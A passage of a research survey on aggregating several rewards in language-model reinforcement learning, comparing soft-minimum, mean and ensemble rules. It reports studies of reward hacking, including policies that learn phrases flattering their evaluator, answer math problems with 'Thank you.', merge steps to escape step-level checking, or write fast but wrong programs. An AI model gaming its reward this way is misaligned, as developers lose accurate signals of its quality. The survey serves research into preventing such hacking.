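| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum, rescaled scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

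Replacing GDPO's mean with a soft minimum raised success from 9.5% to 37.3%, a much larger effect than in any of the RVPO experiments. Most of the difference arose because training with the mean made the model far worse than it was before training. Training with the soft minimum improved it by 3.6 points.

The other large improvement came from rescaling. Gao and colleagues passed each property through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the target, so going far beyond the target adds little reward. This limits each reward before they are combined, and it raised the soft minimum's success rate by another 9.7 points.

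The geometric mean did about as well as the soft minimum. It multiplies the N scores together and takes the Nth root, so one score near zero pulls the whole result towards zero. On a Llama model, the soft minimum had a higher success rate on familiar tasks (43.4% against 40.3%), while the geometric mean had a higher rate on new combinations of properties (37.2% against 35.6%). These results favour rules that penalise a bad score heavily, but they don't show that the soft minimum is the best of those rules. They also don't include a measure of the spread between training runs.

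This experiment adds evidence about neglect but provides little about exploitation. Computer models predicted most of the properties, and the same models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so a molecule that a model wrongly scored highly would count as a success. Laboratory measurements could reveal such errors, but Gao and colleagues worked entirely with predictions.

### Programs that finish quickly

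The robot and fusion controllers described earlier also combine their objectives with smooth minimums, but an experiment by Li and colleagues on writing programs is a closer parallel to the language-model work. They gave one reward for passing all tests and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. They did not try a soft minimum in this experiment, but they did train with the sum of the standardised rewards, which ranks responses in the same order as GDPO's average.

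Qwen3-4B solved 45.9% of the test problems within four attempts before training, 59.3% after training on correctness alone, and 37.2% after training on both correctness and speed. With both rewards, it had learned to write fast programs that gave wrong answers. But the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution rose from 11.3% before training to 20.8%, compared with 16.4% after training on correctness alone. Both rewards were accurate, so the loss of correctness was a case of compensation, in which a high speed reward made up for a low correctness reward. A soft minimum could in principle have reduced it.

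In a harder version, the second reward went only to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The same method then produced programs that exited immediately, and the share of problems solved fell to 12.3%. A soft minimum is less likely to help here, because no program can earn both rewards. Once most programs in a group exit immediately, the soft minimum of the standardised rewards would rank the correct ones last, as it did with the rare correct answer in the negative-answer example.

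## Does it stop hacking when the parts are several reward models, or the steps of a solution?

Researchers have measured hacking more directly in two settings where the combined scores are not separate objectives. In one, several reward models estimate the same quality (an *ensemble*). In the other, each step of a written solution gets its own score. Taking the minimum reduced or delayed hacking in both settings, but policies still learned to produce responses that every score rated too highly.

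### Five reward models for one quality

When all the reward models estimate the same number, their minimum overrates a response only if every model does. A soft minimum weakens this guarantee a little, because with five models it can exceed the lowest estimate by up to (ln 5)/k, or about 1.61/k.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on small language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for true quality. It labeled which response in each pair was better, and they trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, the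 researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

They compared the mean of the five scores, the hard minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. Hahami and colleagues later derived these rules as limits or approximations of the soft minimum. The first test was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n responses and the combined score picks one, without any training. With n up to 12,500, the gold score of the chosen response was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the data contained wrong verdicts. With wrong verdicts in the data, the mean still over-optimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

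The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, both prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which constrained the policy so much that performance fell.

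They also measured how much the five models disagreed. With noisy data, the variance between them grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards responses that only some of the models overrated, an error that a cautious rule can catch.

The set-up probably favoured the ensembles. Human annotators may prefer longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference. Here the gold model defined quality, so its own biases could not count as errors. The remaining errors came from noise and the small models' limits, and these errors are more likely to differ between models.

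### Errors that every model shares

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, then trained five reward models from each with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members did not.

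Reward models that shared pretraining also shared mistakes. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 higher than a single random one. Scores from reward models with the same pretraining rose by 89% as much, and scores from those with different pretraining by only 76% as much.

The next table shows best-of-n results for ensembles with different pretraining. Each number is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting policy.

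| Rule | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat a single model in every setting, but it beat the mean only with the smallest reward models on summaries. This fits the earlier results, since caution should help most when individual models are unreliable. Hahami and colleagues point out that taking the minimum discards information, which matters more if the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, so a variance penalty on such a small ensemble is noisy.

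Taking a minimum over reward models also requires their scores to share a zero point. A model trained on preferences learns only which of two responses to a prompt is better, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't affect training. If one model's scores happened to be two points lower than the others', that model would nearly always supply the minimum, whatever the response. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. RVPO also removes such constants, by standardising within a group.

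In reinforcement learning, the differences between the members mattered more than the rule. With the 220M reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the larger judge's score for dialogue from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models. For the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and for one with different pretraining it fell from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation softened the fall in the former ensemble, where the score ended at 0.24, but worsened it in the latter, where it ended at 0.64. (They did not publish reinforcement-learning results for the minimum.)

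Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some hacks. After training on the mean of such an ensemble, about half of the dialogue answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. Each reward model encouraged the same changes on its own. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the human data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way and therefore agree.

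No rule discussed so far can correct such an error. If all five models overrate a response by the same amount c, the mean, minimum and soft minimum all rise by c, and the variance between the models does not change.

### What later work on ensembles adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose that judge j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J judges, uⱼ belongs to that judge alone, and all these parts are independent. Then

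variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the error. Their disagreement does not depend on the shared error c, so it can be low even when c is large. Correlated judges also add little. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then J judges are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.

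Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. If the true quality of each response rose by any amount h and every judge's error fell by h, all the scores would stay the same. The proof therefore applies to any way of combining the scores, including a soft minimum. Finding the shared error requires an outside measurement of quality, which has errors of its own. Noise in a single outside judge looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share, so they recommend two outside measurements that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Eisenstein and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their larger judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. A judge without that training found more hacking.

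Choosing from more responses makes the remaining error worse. If the errors of the mean are normally distributed and average zero, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of that error. This limit is 1.7 standard deviations for 4 responses and 4.3 for 12,500.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward is close to the true one on the base model's responses, a policy's gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. The paper also derives how quickly an averaged ensemble approaches the true reward. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the members share, so the ensemble approaches the true reward only if their errors cancel.

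Choosing judges from different model families is an obvious way to make their errors less alike. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this on school mathematics problems. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

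They then averaged the rewards from the policy itself and three fixed models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the result is equivalent to 31%, while a plain average would be 75%. They report that *most* evaluators approved of the new patterns, so a strict minimum, which they did not test, might have delayed the collapse if one evaluator consistently objected. Showing the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

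### Scoring every step of a solution

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Cheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained one on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. Their software treats every double line break as the start of a new step.

Developers who use such a model to choose between finished solutions often compare the lowest step scores, since one wrong step can ruin the result. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up instead. The *return* of a step, which determines how training adjusts it, is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. To bring the two into line, Cheng and colleagues developed a method called PURE, which changes each score rᵢ before the addition:

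rᵢ* = wᵢ rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the same weight as in a soft minimum, taken over the steps at temperature T.

The changed scores of a solution's steps add up to the softmin-weighted average described earlier, not to the soft minimum. As T goes to 0, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step's score becomes 0. The return is then the lowest score for each step up to and including the worst, and 0 for later steps, so the blame falls on the mistake and the steps that led to it.

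Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed solution from training. It begins with three "thinking" steps, which restate the problem and describe a plan, and goes wrong at the fifth step. The table gives the returns before any comparison with other solutions. They used T = 1 for the illustration and T = 0.1 in training, so the last column repeats the calculation at T = 0.1.

| Step | Score | Return, plain sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 |
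|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

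With the plain sum, training makes the three thinking steps more likely and everything after them less likely, including the correct fourth step. Planning is easier to get right than solving, so the same thing happens in many failed solutions, and the policy learns to plan without solving. In one example, it listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression and never calculated anything. Each additional step with a positive score also increases the sum, so more planning brings more reward.

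The changed scores give every step of the failed solution a negative return. Dividing the plain sum by the number of steps would limit its size but not change any signs, so an ordinary average would still favour the thinking steps here. Cheng and colleagues did not report a training run with an average.

### Collapse under the sum, and a delay under the minimum

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at around step 25. According to *Logs of PURE*, the training records they published, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks by step 80, down from 39.5% before training. By step 300 its process reward had risen, while the share of correct answers had fallen almost to zero.

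With the changed scores, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But when the process reward model was the only source of reward, hacking still set in at step 270, and it did so in every experiment of this kind. To prevent it, Cheng and colleagues added a second reward of 1 for a correct final answer on a tenth of the problems, about 800. They report each model's best checkpoint:

| Rewards | AMC23 | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
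|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Step scores only | 60.0% | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Correct answers only, all problems | 60.0% | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers on 10% | 82.5% | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The best model's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained models are within a point of each other. The combination also had the highest average on two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so its advantage may be real, but these are single runs. The claim that it is more efficient is better supported, because it needed a tenth of the known answers and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

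*Logs of PURE* also reports that training with summed step scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers. It reached an average of 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum with the same number of answers. So the minimum seems to have been essential when known answers were scarce, but to have made little difference when they were plentiful.

The choice of T had a moderate effect. In shorter runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1, compared with 38.6% before training.

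### The hacks that remained

In one hack, the model stopped writing double line breaks, so the process reward model received the whole solution as a single step and could no longer check its parts. In one example, the model wrote its calculation of a length in a triangle as a single step and got √545 instead of 30.

Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to judge whether a response did better than others. They had first subtracted an average step reward once for every step. If the baseline is 0.2 per step and two solutions each earn 0.8 in total, a one-step solution is left with 0.6 and a four-step solution with nothing. To remedy this, they spread the baseline over tokens, dividing by the maximum response length, so that the number of line breaks no longer matters.

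In the other hack, the model wrote no solution and answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. Training on step scores alone eventually ended this way. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step before it can see whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it scored well. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack inevitable with such a model. Known answers on 10% of the problems prevented it in their runs, and they suggest that a process reward model that writes out its assessment might also help.

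Checking final answers against known ones did not prevent every failure. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled, some long and extremely repetitive responses reached the correct final answer at step 361 and earned the full reward. Training collapsed by step 365. Withholding the reward from responses that an automatic measure flagged as repetitive did not help much, because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms. The process reward model's training data contained no such repetition, and the model did not penalise it, so none of the scores reflected the problem.

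### Does a minimum reward having fewer steps?

Arithmetically, taking the minimum favours shorter solutions, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If step scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest score averages −1.16 for 5 steps, −1.54 for 10 and −1.87 for 20. A soft minimum has a milder form of this bias. Because it averages the exponentials, its expected value at k = 1 falls from 0 for one step and levels off near −0.5 for very many.

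Some of this is deserved, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time, a 5-step solution is entirely right 77% of the time and a 20-step one only 36%. But stopping early also avoids mistakes. If the failed solution in the table had ended after its three thinking steps, their scores would be the same, because the process reward model scores each step without the later ones. The sum would rise from 2.54 to 2.71, but the minimum would rise from −0.70 to 0.75. Completing the problem correctly could not raise the minimum further, while each correct step would add to the sum.

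The minimum therefore probably contributed to the "Thank you." responses, even though the immediate cause was a reward model that could not detect an unfinished solution. It may have delayed them because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes, and a policy that starts out solving problems rarely stops after one sentence. Cheng and colleagues did not run a test that would separate the two causes. The baseline is enough to explain the single-step answers, since they stopped being a problem once it changed.

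### What carries over to separate objectives

The incentive to have fewer parts mostly disappears when the parts are separate objectives, because the developer sets the list. In RVPO, the prompt determines which criteria apply, so a response cannot remove one. The incentive would return if the response could affect the list. For example, if the software dropped the criterion "every cited source exists" whenever an answer cited nothing, the policy could avoid a low score on it by never citing anything.

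In an ensemble of reward models, one low score is evidence that the high ones are wrong, which is why a single accurate model can keep the minimum from being inflated. But when the scores measure different goals, a low safety score isn't evidence that the helpfulness score is inflated. The hard minimum also suits the steps of a solution better than it suits most lists of goals, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole solution, while a badly formatted answer may still be useful.

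The problem of shared errors applies fully when one judge marks every criterion, as in the medical-rubric runs. The most promising remedy to borrow is using known answers on a small share of the prompts, which helped both Cheng and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts. Cheng and colleagues added the reward for correct answers outside their minimum, so a low step score could not mask it. No one has tested whether checking one objective on 10% of prompts would also stop a policy from exploiting the rewards for the others.

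## When does a soft minimum make things worse?

A soft minimum limits the effect of scores that are too high, but it magnifies the effect of scores that are too low. Suppose a response deserves 0 on each of three channels, and a judge makes a three-point error on one of them. The combined score, which should be 0, becomes:

| Rule | Judge's score 3 points too high | Judge's score 3 points too low |
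|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Soft minimum, k = 0.5 | 0.60 | −1.54 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 0.38 | −2.00 |
| Soft minimum, k = 2 | 0.20 | −2.45 |
| Hard minimum | 0.00 | −3.00 |

At k = 2, the error that is too low moves the total about 12 times as far as the one that is too high. Errors much smaller than 1/k move the total almost equally far in either direction.

The formula applies the same penalty to a low score whatever caused it. If a response has a Z-score of −2 for citing its sources, the model may have invented a source, or the judge may have overlooked a real one. Montero and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and warn that the method may amplify noise from unreliable channels.

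Standardising cancels any error that shifts every response in a group by the same amount, so the most harmful errors affect only a few responses. If 16 equally good responses are scored on five criteria and the judge wrongly fails one response on one criterion, that response gets a Z-score of −3.75 on that criterion. This lowers its mean to −0.75 and its soft minimum at k = 1 to −2.23. If the judge instead wrongly passes one response on a criterion that all 16 should fail, its mean rises to 0.75 but its soft minimum rises only to 0.22.

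### Corrupting one channel on purpose

Montero and colleagues used the medical rubrics and the 3B model to test how much weight an unreliable channel receives. They chose the rubric position that was consistently the weakest in normal runs and corrupted its verdicts. Symmetric noise flipped verdicts in both directions, while a "harsh judge" turned each pass into a fail with a probability of 25% and left fails unchanged. They trained five times per condition with each of three rules: the mean, the soft minimum with k rising from 0.5 to 2, and the hard minimum.

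The table gives the channel's weight in the aggregation as a multiple of an equal share, 1/M. Under the mean it is always 1.

| Condition | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 1.009 | 0.922 |
| Symmetric noise, p = 0.25 | 1.122 | 1.703 |
| Symmetric noise, p = 0.5 | 1.194 | 2.095 |
| Harsh judge, p = 0.25 | 1.060 | 1.174 |

The paper does not define p for the symmetric noise. If it is the chance of flipping a verdict, as it is for the harsh judge, then p = 0.5 turns the verdicts into coin tosses. In that case, a channel with no information gained weight under both the hard and the soft minimum. On a rubric with ten criteria, the mean gives each channel a weight of 10%. The hard minimum gave this channel 2.095 times that, so it took about 21% of its scores from coin tosses. Under the soft minimum, the channel's weight would be about 12%.

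A noisy criterion gets more weight because its scores vary within a group. Suppose that all 16 responses get the same verdict on nine of ten criteria, and that half of them pass the tenth at random. At k = 2, the tenth criterion gets 44% of the weight in the responses that fail it and 2% in those that pass, or 23% on average. The effect is much weaker at k = 0.5, where the experiment's schedule started. A constant k of 2 would therefore probably have given the noisy channel more than 1.19 times its share.

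The corruption did not visibly harm the trained models. Their HealthBench scores differed from those of the uncorrupted runs by −0.007 to +0.008. Montero and colleagues also kept the original verdicts to check whether the corrupted scores drifted away from them during training. The difference in drift stayed within about 0.015.

They describe this as no detectable harm at this sample size, not as proof of no harm. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the main experiment, the final scores of the five soft-minimum runs at 3B had a standard deviation of 0.020, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.013. The corruption also affected only one of at least five criteria.

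#### Errors that a policy can learn

A more serious limitation is that the errors were independent for each response. A policy can't learn to avoid random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses this case for a single yes-or-no reward and finds that random flips weaken the training signal. The average gap between the scores of good and bad responses is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With a 25% chance of a flip in each direction, the gap is halved, but good responses still score higher on average.

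A soft minimum can train the policy toward the wrong behavior when a judge's errors depend on the content of a response. Suppose a safety judge wrongly marks every answer that names a drug dose as dangerous, while a completeness judge correctly rewards the dose. If 4 of 16 answers name a dose, they have Z-scores of −1.68 on safety and 1.68 on completeness, and the other twelve have 0.56 and −0.56. The mean of the two scores is 0 for all 16 answers, so it favors neither group. At k = 1, the soft minimum is −1.02 for the answers with a dose and −0.15 for the others, so training teaches the policy to leave doses out. If 12 of the 16 named a dose, the soft minimum would favor the answers with a dose instead. Montero and colleagues say their tests do not cover judges whose errors depend on a feature of the output.

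Rules based on a minimum can tolerate random noise better than the alternatives. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) compares two ways of using step scores to search for solutions. When normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 was added to the scores, a "maximin" search lost 1.4% of its accuracy and the other method lost 12.7%. The test used only 100 problems. The paper attributes the difference partly to the maximin search keeping a wider range of partial solutions, which a soft minimum over reward channels does not do.

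### Finding the unreliable judges

Developers could respond by identifying unreliable channels and giving them less weight. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for safety rules that takes little compute. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. People had already chosen the response they preferred in each pair. For each rule, the researchers measured how often its ratings agreed with the human choice and how evenly the ratings were spread over the possible marks. They measured spread by *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of ratings at each mark. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same mark and highest if all marks are equally common.

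Rules whose ratings had higher entropy agreed less often with people. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and agreement was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore averages the rules with fixed weights proportional to exp(−H/τ), where H is the entropy of a rule's ratings and τ is 2 by default. These weights look like those of a soft minimum, but they depend on a rule's ratings over the whole dataset, not on the current response's scores.

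Li, Chen and colleagues tested the combined score on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. On its safety tasks, an 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 88.5% of the time with ENCORE's weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. With a different base model, the figures were 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. With the first model, most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

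No policy was trained on the combined score, so the results don't show whether the weights would still work when a policy is optimized against them. Entropy is also an indirect sign of reliability. A criterion that half the responses really meet has the same entropy as a coin toss. A harsh judge can look more reliable than a fair one, because if it turns a 50% pass rate into 37.5%, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.662. If a policy learned to earn full marks on an exploited channel, that channel's entropy would fall towards zero, so recalculating the weights during training would increase the channel's influence.

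The paper also offers a proof that a rule with maximum entropy gets almost no weight when the weights are learned from human preferences. But the proof assumes that such a rule does not rate the preferred response higher than the other response, and high entropy alone does not guarantee this.

For yes-or-no criteria like those in the medical rubrics, the correction would be small in any case. Their entropy is at most ln 2, so at τ = 2 a criterion with evenly split verdicts keeps 71% of the weight of one that gives every response the same verdict.

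Yuan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from variable scores. Their adaptive method gives a reward more weight when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, because they take this as a sign that the model has not yet mastered the skill. This is reasonable in their mathematics runs, where fixed rules computed the rewards. When a fallible judge gives the scores, the variation could come from the judge instead. Testing the judge on a sample of responses with trusted verdicts measures its accuracy directly, so it doesn't have to be guessed from the variation.

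### Losing track of priorities

Once a developer knows that a channel is unreliable or unimportant, the aggregation has to account for this. The medical rubrics came with priority weights, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Montero and colleagues multiplied the raw scores by these weights in their standard method, but standardising the weighted scores divides the weights out again, so essential and optional criteria counted equally.

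They then tried multiplying the Z-scores instead, in single runs of the 7B model:

| Method | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, weights cancelled | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| GDPO, weights applied to Z-scores | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Soft minimum, k from 0.5 to 2, weights cancelled | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| The same, weights applied to Z-scores | 0.192 | 0.078 |
| Soft minimum, k from 1 to 2, weights applied to Z-scores | 0.201 | 0.000 |
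| Soft minimum, k = 2, weights applied to Z-scores | 0.160 | 0.106 |

The gap of 0.009 between the two best final scores means little because each comes from a single run. GDPO's improvement with priority weights is less likely to be chance, because over five runs at this size, GDPO without the weights had an average final score of 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The soft minimum averaged 0.152, so its score of 0.204 was better than usual. Priority weights may therefore prevent the late decline at least as well as a soft minimum does, and repeated runs of weighted GDPO would test this.

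The same weights seem to have hurt the soft minimum. One possible reason is the side effect of scaling described earlier, which can make an optional criterion the bottleneck of a response that does well on everything. Putting the weights inside the average would avoid this:

−(1/k) ln Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−k Zⱼ), where the weights aⱼ sum to 1

In the weighted version, a criterion with 0.3 times the weight of another counts as if its score were (1/k) ln(1/0.3) higher, which is 0.60 points at k = 2. Montero and colleagues did not test this version.

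In a controlled test at 3B, the weakest channel's Z-scores were multiplied by 0.2. Its weight fell to 0.826 of an equal share under the soft minimum and 0.304 under the hard minimum. Scaling also shrinks any change in the original Z-score to a fifth before it enters the formula, so the channel's full influence under the soft minimum was about 0.17 of an equal share, close to the 0.2 that the mean would give. Scaling the Z-scores can thus reduce a channel's influence by roughly the intended amount on average, although the 7B runs give no sign that this improves the model.

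The weights in an ordinary weighted sum can also fail to set priorities. In the negative-answer experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues varied the weight on the flawed reward from 0.5 down to 0.1. The smallest Qwen model eventually gave negative answers almost all the time at every weight, and smaller weights only delayed this. On a hard problem, a group may contain no correct answer. If one of 16 responses then earns 0.1 for being negative and the others earn nothing, GRPO's standardisation gives it an advantage of 3.75, the same as with a weight of 1. With the 4B model, a weight of 0.1 did prevent the shift to negative answers.

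### Objectives that conflict or cannot be met

Suppose the policy can hardly make any progress on the first of three objectives. Response A has raw scores of [0, 0.9, 0.9], and response B has [0.05, 0.3, 0.3]. B is very slightly better on the first objective but much worse on the other two.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 0.504 | 0.210 |
| Soft minimum, k = 10 | 0.110 | 0.145 |
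| Hard minimum | 0.000 | 0.050 |

At k = 10, a gain of 0.05 on the objective that can barely improve outweighs a loss of 0.6 on each of the others. Most of the training pressure goes to that objective, and the policy may lose real abilities in exchange for a negligible improvement.

Standardising removes the problem if every response scores exactly 0 on that objective, but otherwise it makes tiny differences look large. If half of the group scores 0.05 and the other half scores 0, the Z-scores are 0.97 and −0.97, the same as if the first half had fully succeeded and the other half had scored 0.

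Whether an objective is attainable can depend on the prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that when a method trains towards a single target reward for all prompts, some prompts do not allow a reward that high, and pushing the model towards it anyway encourages shortcuts. RVPO avoids a common target because its standardisation compares responses only with others to the same prompt, but this does not identify which of a prompt's objectives are out of reach.

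When two objectives conflict, a soft minimum favours a compromise, which may be the worst outcome. For example, suppose responses to a request for dangerous instructions are scored on safety and helpfulness. A full refusal scores [1, 0], full compliance [0, 1] and a half-complete set of instructions [0.5, 0.5]. The mean gives all three 0.5, but the soft minimum scores the half-complete instructions highest at any k, so the policy would learn to help a little with dangerous requests. A weighted mean with a higher weight on safety would score the refusal highest. With a soft minimum, the developer could instead drop the helpfulness channel for such prompts, but would first need a way to recognise them.

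### The objective nobody measures

No way of combining rewards can protect a quality that none of them measures. Under a soft minimum, the policy may even sacrifice such a quality to raise its lowest score. For example, if completeness scores lowest, the policy may add material until the answer is tediously long.

Adding rewards can reduce the problem if the new ones happen to reflect the missing quality. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, observed this with *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects the prompt asks for, including details such as their number and colour. When they trained on GenEval alone, the models drew the right objects but often simplified the scene or left out the background, because GenEval does not check the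 background. When they added HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, the backgrounds became richer and the compositions more natural.

The second reward delayed the hacking and made it milder, but did not eliminate it. Liang and colleagues report that shortcuts can still take over if training continues long enough, so they recommend stopping early. A preference reward also brings its own weaknesses, as models trained on such rewards tended to repeat the styles, colours and layouts that the reward model scored highly.

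Their evidence for the delay is example images and their own observations. They did not measure how often hacking occurred. They combined the rewards with fixed weights, so the experiment did not directly test a soft minimum. Part of the benefit may have come from weaker pressure on each reward. After the same number of training iterations, the larger model reached a GenEval score of 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.924 when trained on three rewards together.

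Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty only slowed hacking. Models trained with and without the penalty showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar rewards. The researchers do not report the same comparison for training on several rewards, so we cannot tell how much of the delay in that case came from measuring more of what makes an image good and how much came from slower progress on GenEval.

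## How does it compare with other ways of keeping one reward from dominating?

In a soft minimum, a channel's influence depends on how its score compares with the response's other scores. Other methods flatten each reward on its own, set a target for its average, protect the group of people the model serves worst, or change the weights during training. The methods also differ in what the developer must know before training.

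### Flattening each reward separately

A curve that levels off at high values limits what an inflated score can add. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve for reward models that learn from human preferences. These models treat the probability that people prefer one response to another as σ of the difference between the two scores, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues pick a reference response for each prompt and call another response good if people would prefer it to the reference. A response with score r is then good with probability

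p = σ(r − r_ref)

The goal is to multiply each response's original probability by p = σ(r − r_ref), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(u), where u is the training reward, and rescales in the same way. Training on u = ln p = ln σ(r − r_ref) therefore achieves the goal.

With several properties, the goal is a response that is good on all of them, a logical AND. Wang and colleagues assume that the judgements on different properties are independent for any given prompt and response. The probability of passing every judgement is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

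u = Σⱼ ln σ(rⱼ − r_ref,ⱼ)

They illustrate this with two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the second with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, measured from the reference, sum to 4.39 for both responses, so a plain sum scores them equally. The first response's probability of being good on both is 0.81, about 1.8 times the second's 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response.

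The independence assumption affects this factor but not which response wins. Without independence, the balanced response's probability of being good on both properties could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, while the other's could be at most 0.45. In closer cases the assumption could determine which response ranks higher, and we can't check it from the separate scores.

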